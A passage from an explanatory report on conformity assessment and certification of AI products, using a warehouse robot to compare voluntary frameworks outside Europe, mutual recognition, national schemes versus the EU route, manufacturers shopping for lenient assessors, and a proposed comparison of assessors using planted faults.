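The maker should also keep the distance error from every encounter, so that an assessor with a stricter limit can recount the failures, as the engineers did for the lower stopping threshold. A recount isn't possible from a report that states only that the network "passed".

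### Voluntary approaches outside Europe

The United Kingdom relies on existing sector regulators and encourages a market in independent assurance services. The government does not issue a general AI certificate, but accredited bodies can certify a company's management system.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Companies can follow it without any outside check, and the institute does not certify that they have. Some researchers want licensed, independent organisations to provide such checks. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that such an organisation should assess one defined service or decision process, and that its findings should not extend to a developer, a model family or a brand. This would prevent a robot maker from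 using a good result in one warehouse to advertise all its products. The paper also argues that many tools do not need outside verification, since internal tests or existing sector rules may be enough.

Japan's machine-learning quality guideline derives requirements for the data and the model from the qualities that users need, such as a low risk of accidents. Singapore's AI Verify combines software tests with questions about a company's procedures and produces a report. Neither certifies a product. The robot's maker could use the Japanese guideline to plan its tests and AI Verify to organise some of the results, but a customer would still have to judge whether the results were good enough.

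### Mutual recognition

Mutual recognition means that one country accepts an assessment carried out in another. Within the EU, a notified body in Austria can assess a high-risk product that the manufacturer then sells in all member states. A German buyer may value a certificate that TÜV Austria issues under its own catalogue, but no authority has to accept it in place of the required assessment. International agreements between accreditation bodies do not cover the certificate, because the scheme is not accredited.

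Swiss assessments depend on an agreement between Switzerland and the EU that covers particular groups of products. The part on medical devices stopped applying to new devices in 2021 because the two sides had not updated it. Swiss manufacturers then faced additional requirements for selling devices in the EU. A company that chooses a Swiss assessor therefore has to check whether the agreement covers its product at the time of sale.

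### National schemes or one EU route?

Speed is a good argument for national schemes. TÜV Austria began work on its catalogue in 2019 and published the first version in 2021. The EU standards on accuracy and robustness had not reached public comment by May 2026. Buyers could therefore get some outside assessment years before the law required it.

National schemes also allow experiments. TÜV Austria developed a statistical audit, the Swiss team automated repeated tests, and MISSION KI adapted parts of earlier catalogues for small companies. An approach that works badly affects only those who chose it, whereas a mistake in a harmonised standard could affect manufacturers across the EU. Local projects can also offer practical help. The companies in Baden-Württemberg could discuss their products with lawyers and engineers who knew both the technology and the region's industry.

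Each additional scheme takes time, and buyers can easily confuse the marks. TÜV Austria and TÜV Saarland are separate companies with their own requirements, although their names suggest a common test. The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, one of whose institutes wrote the German catalogue, has urged the government to support uniform enforcement of the AI Act across the EU and to oppose fragmentation. This is compatible with the catalogue, because companies can share methods for finding faults without needing a different certificate in every country.

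Competing schemes also let a manufacturer shop for the easiest assessor. Suppose five assessors each use a fair test that passes an unsafe robot 5% of the time. If the manufacturer tries all five with independent samples and advertises only a pass, the unsafe robot has a 23% chance of getting at least one certificate. The risk is higher if one assessor is less strict than the others.

The EU route limits how far manufacturers can shop around for a lenient assessor. A manufacturer applying to a notified body must declare that it has not made the same application to another, and notified bodies must inform each other about refusals. But manufacturers can choose which body to approach first, and the bodies depend on their fees. Assessors working under the same law may still differ in strictness unless authorities compare their decisions.

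The case for a single EU route is stronger than the case for national schemes when deciding whether a high-risk product may be sold, because people near a robot face the same danger whichever country its assessor comes from. National schemes remain useful for developing methods and for assessing products that do not legally require assessment. They would contribute more if their operators published their methods and results. Autischer and colleagues, for example, could not try TÜV Austria's catalogue because the full version was not public.

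The existing trials also applied different schemes to different systems, so they cannot show which scheme finds the most faults. For a better comparison, organisers could plant known faults in one robot, such as leaked test images, an outdated map and a distance measured to the torso instead of the foot, and put it through several assessments. They could then compare how many faults each assessor found, how many false alarms it raised and how many hours it needed.
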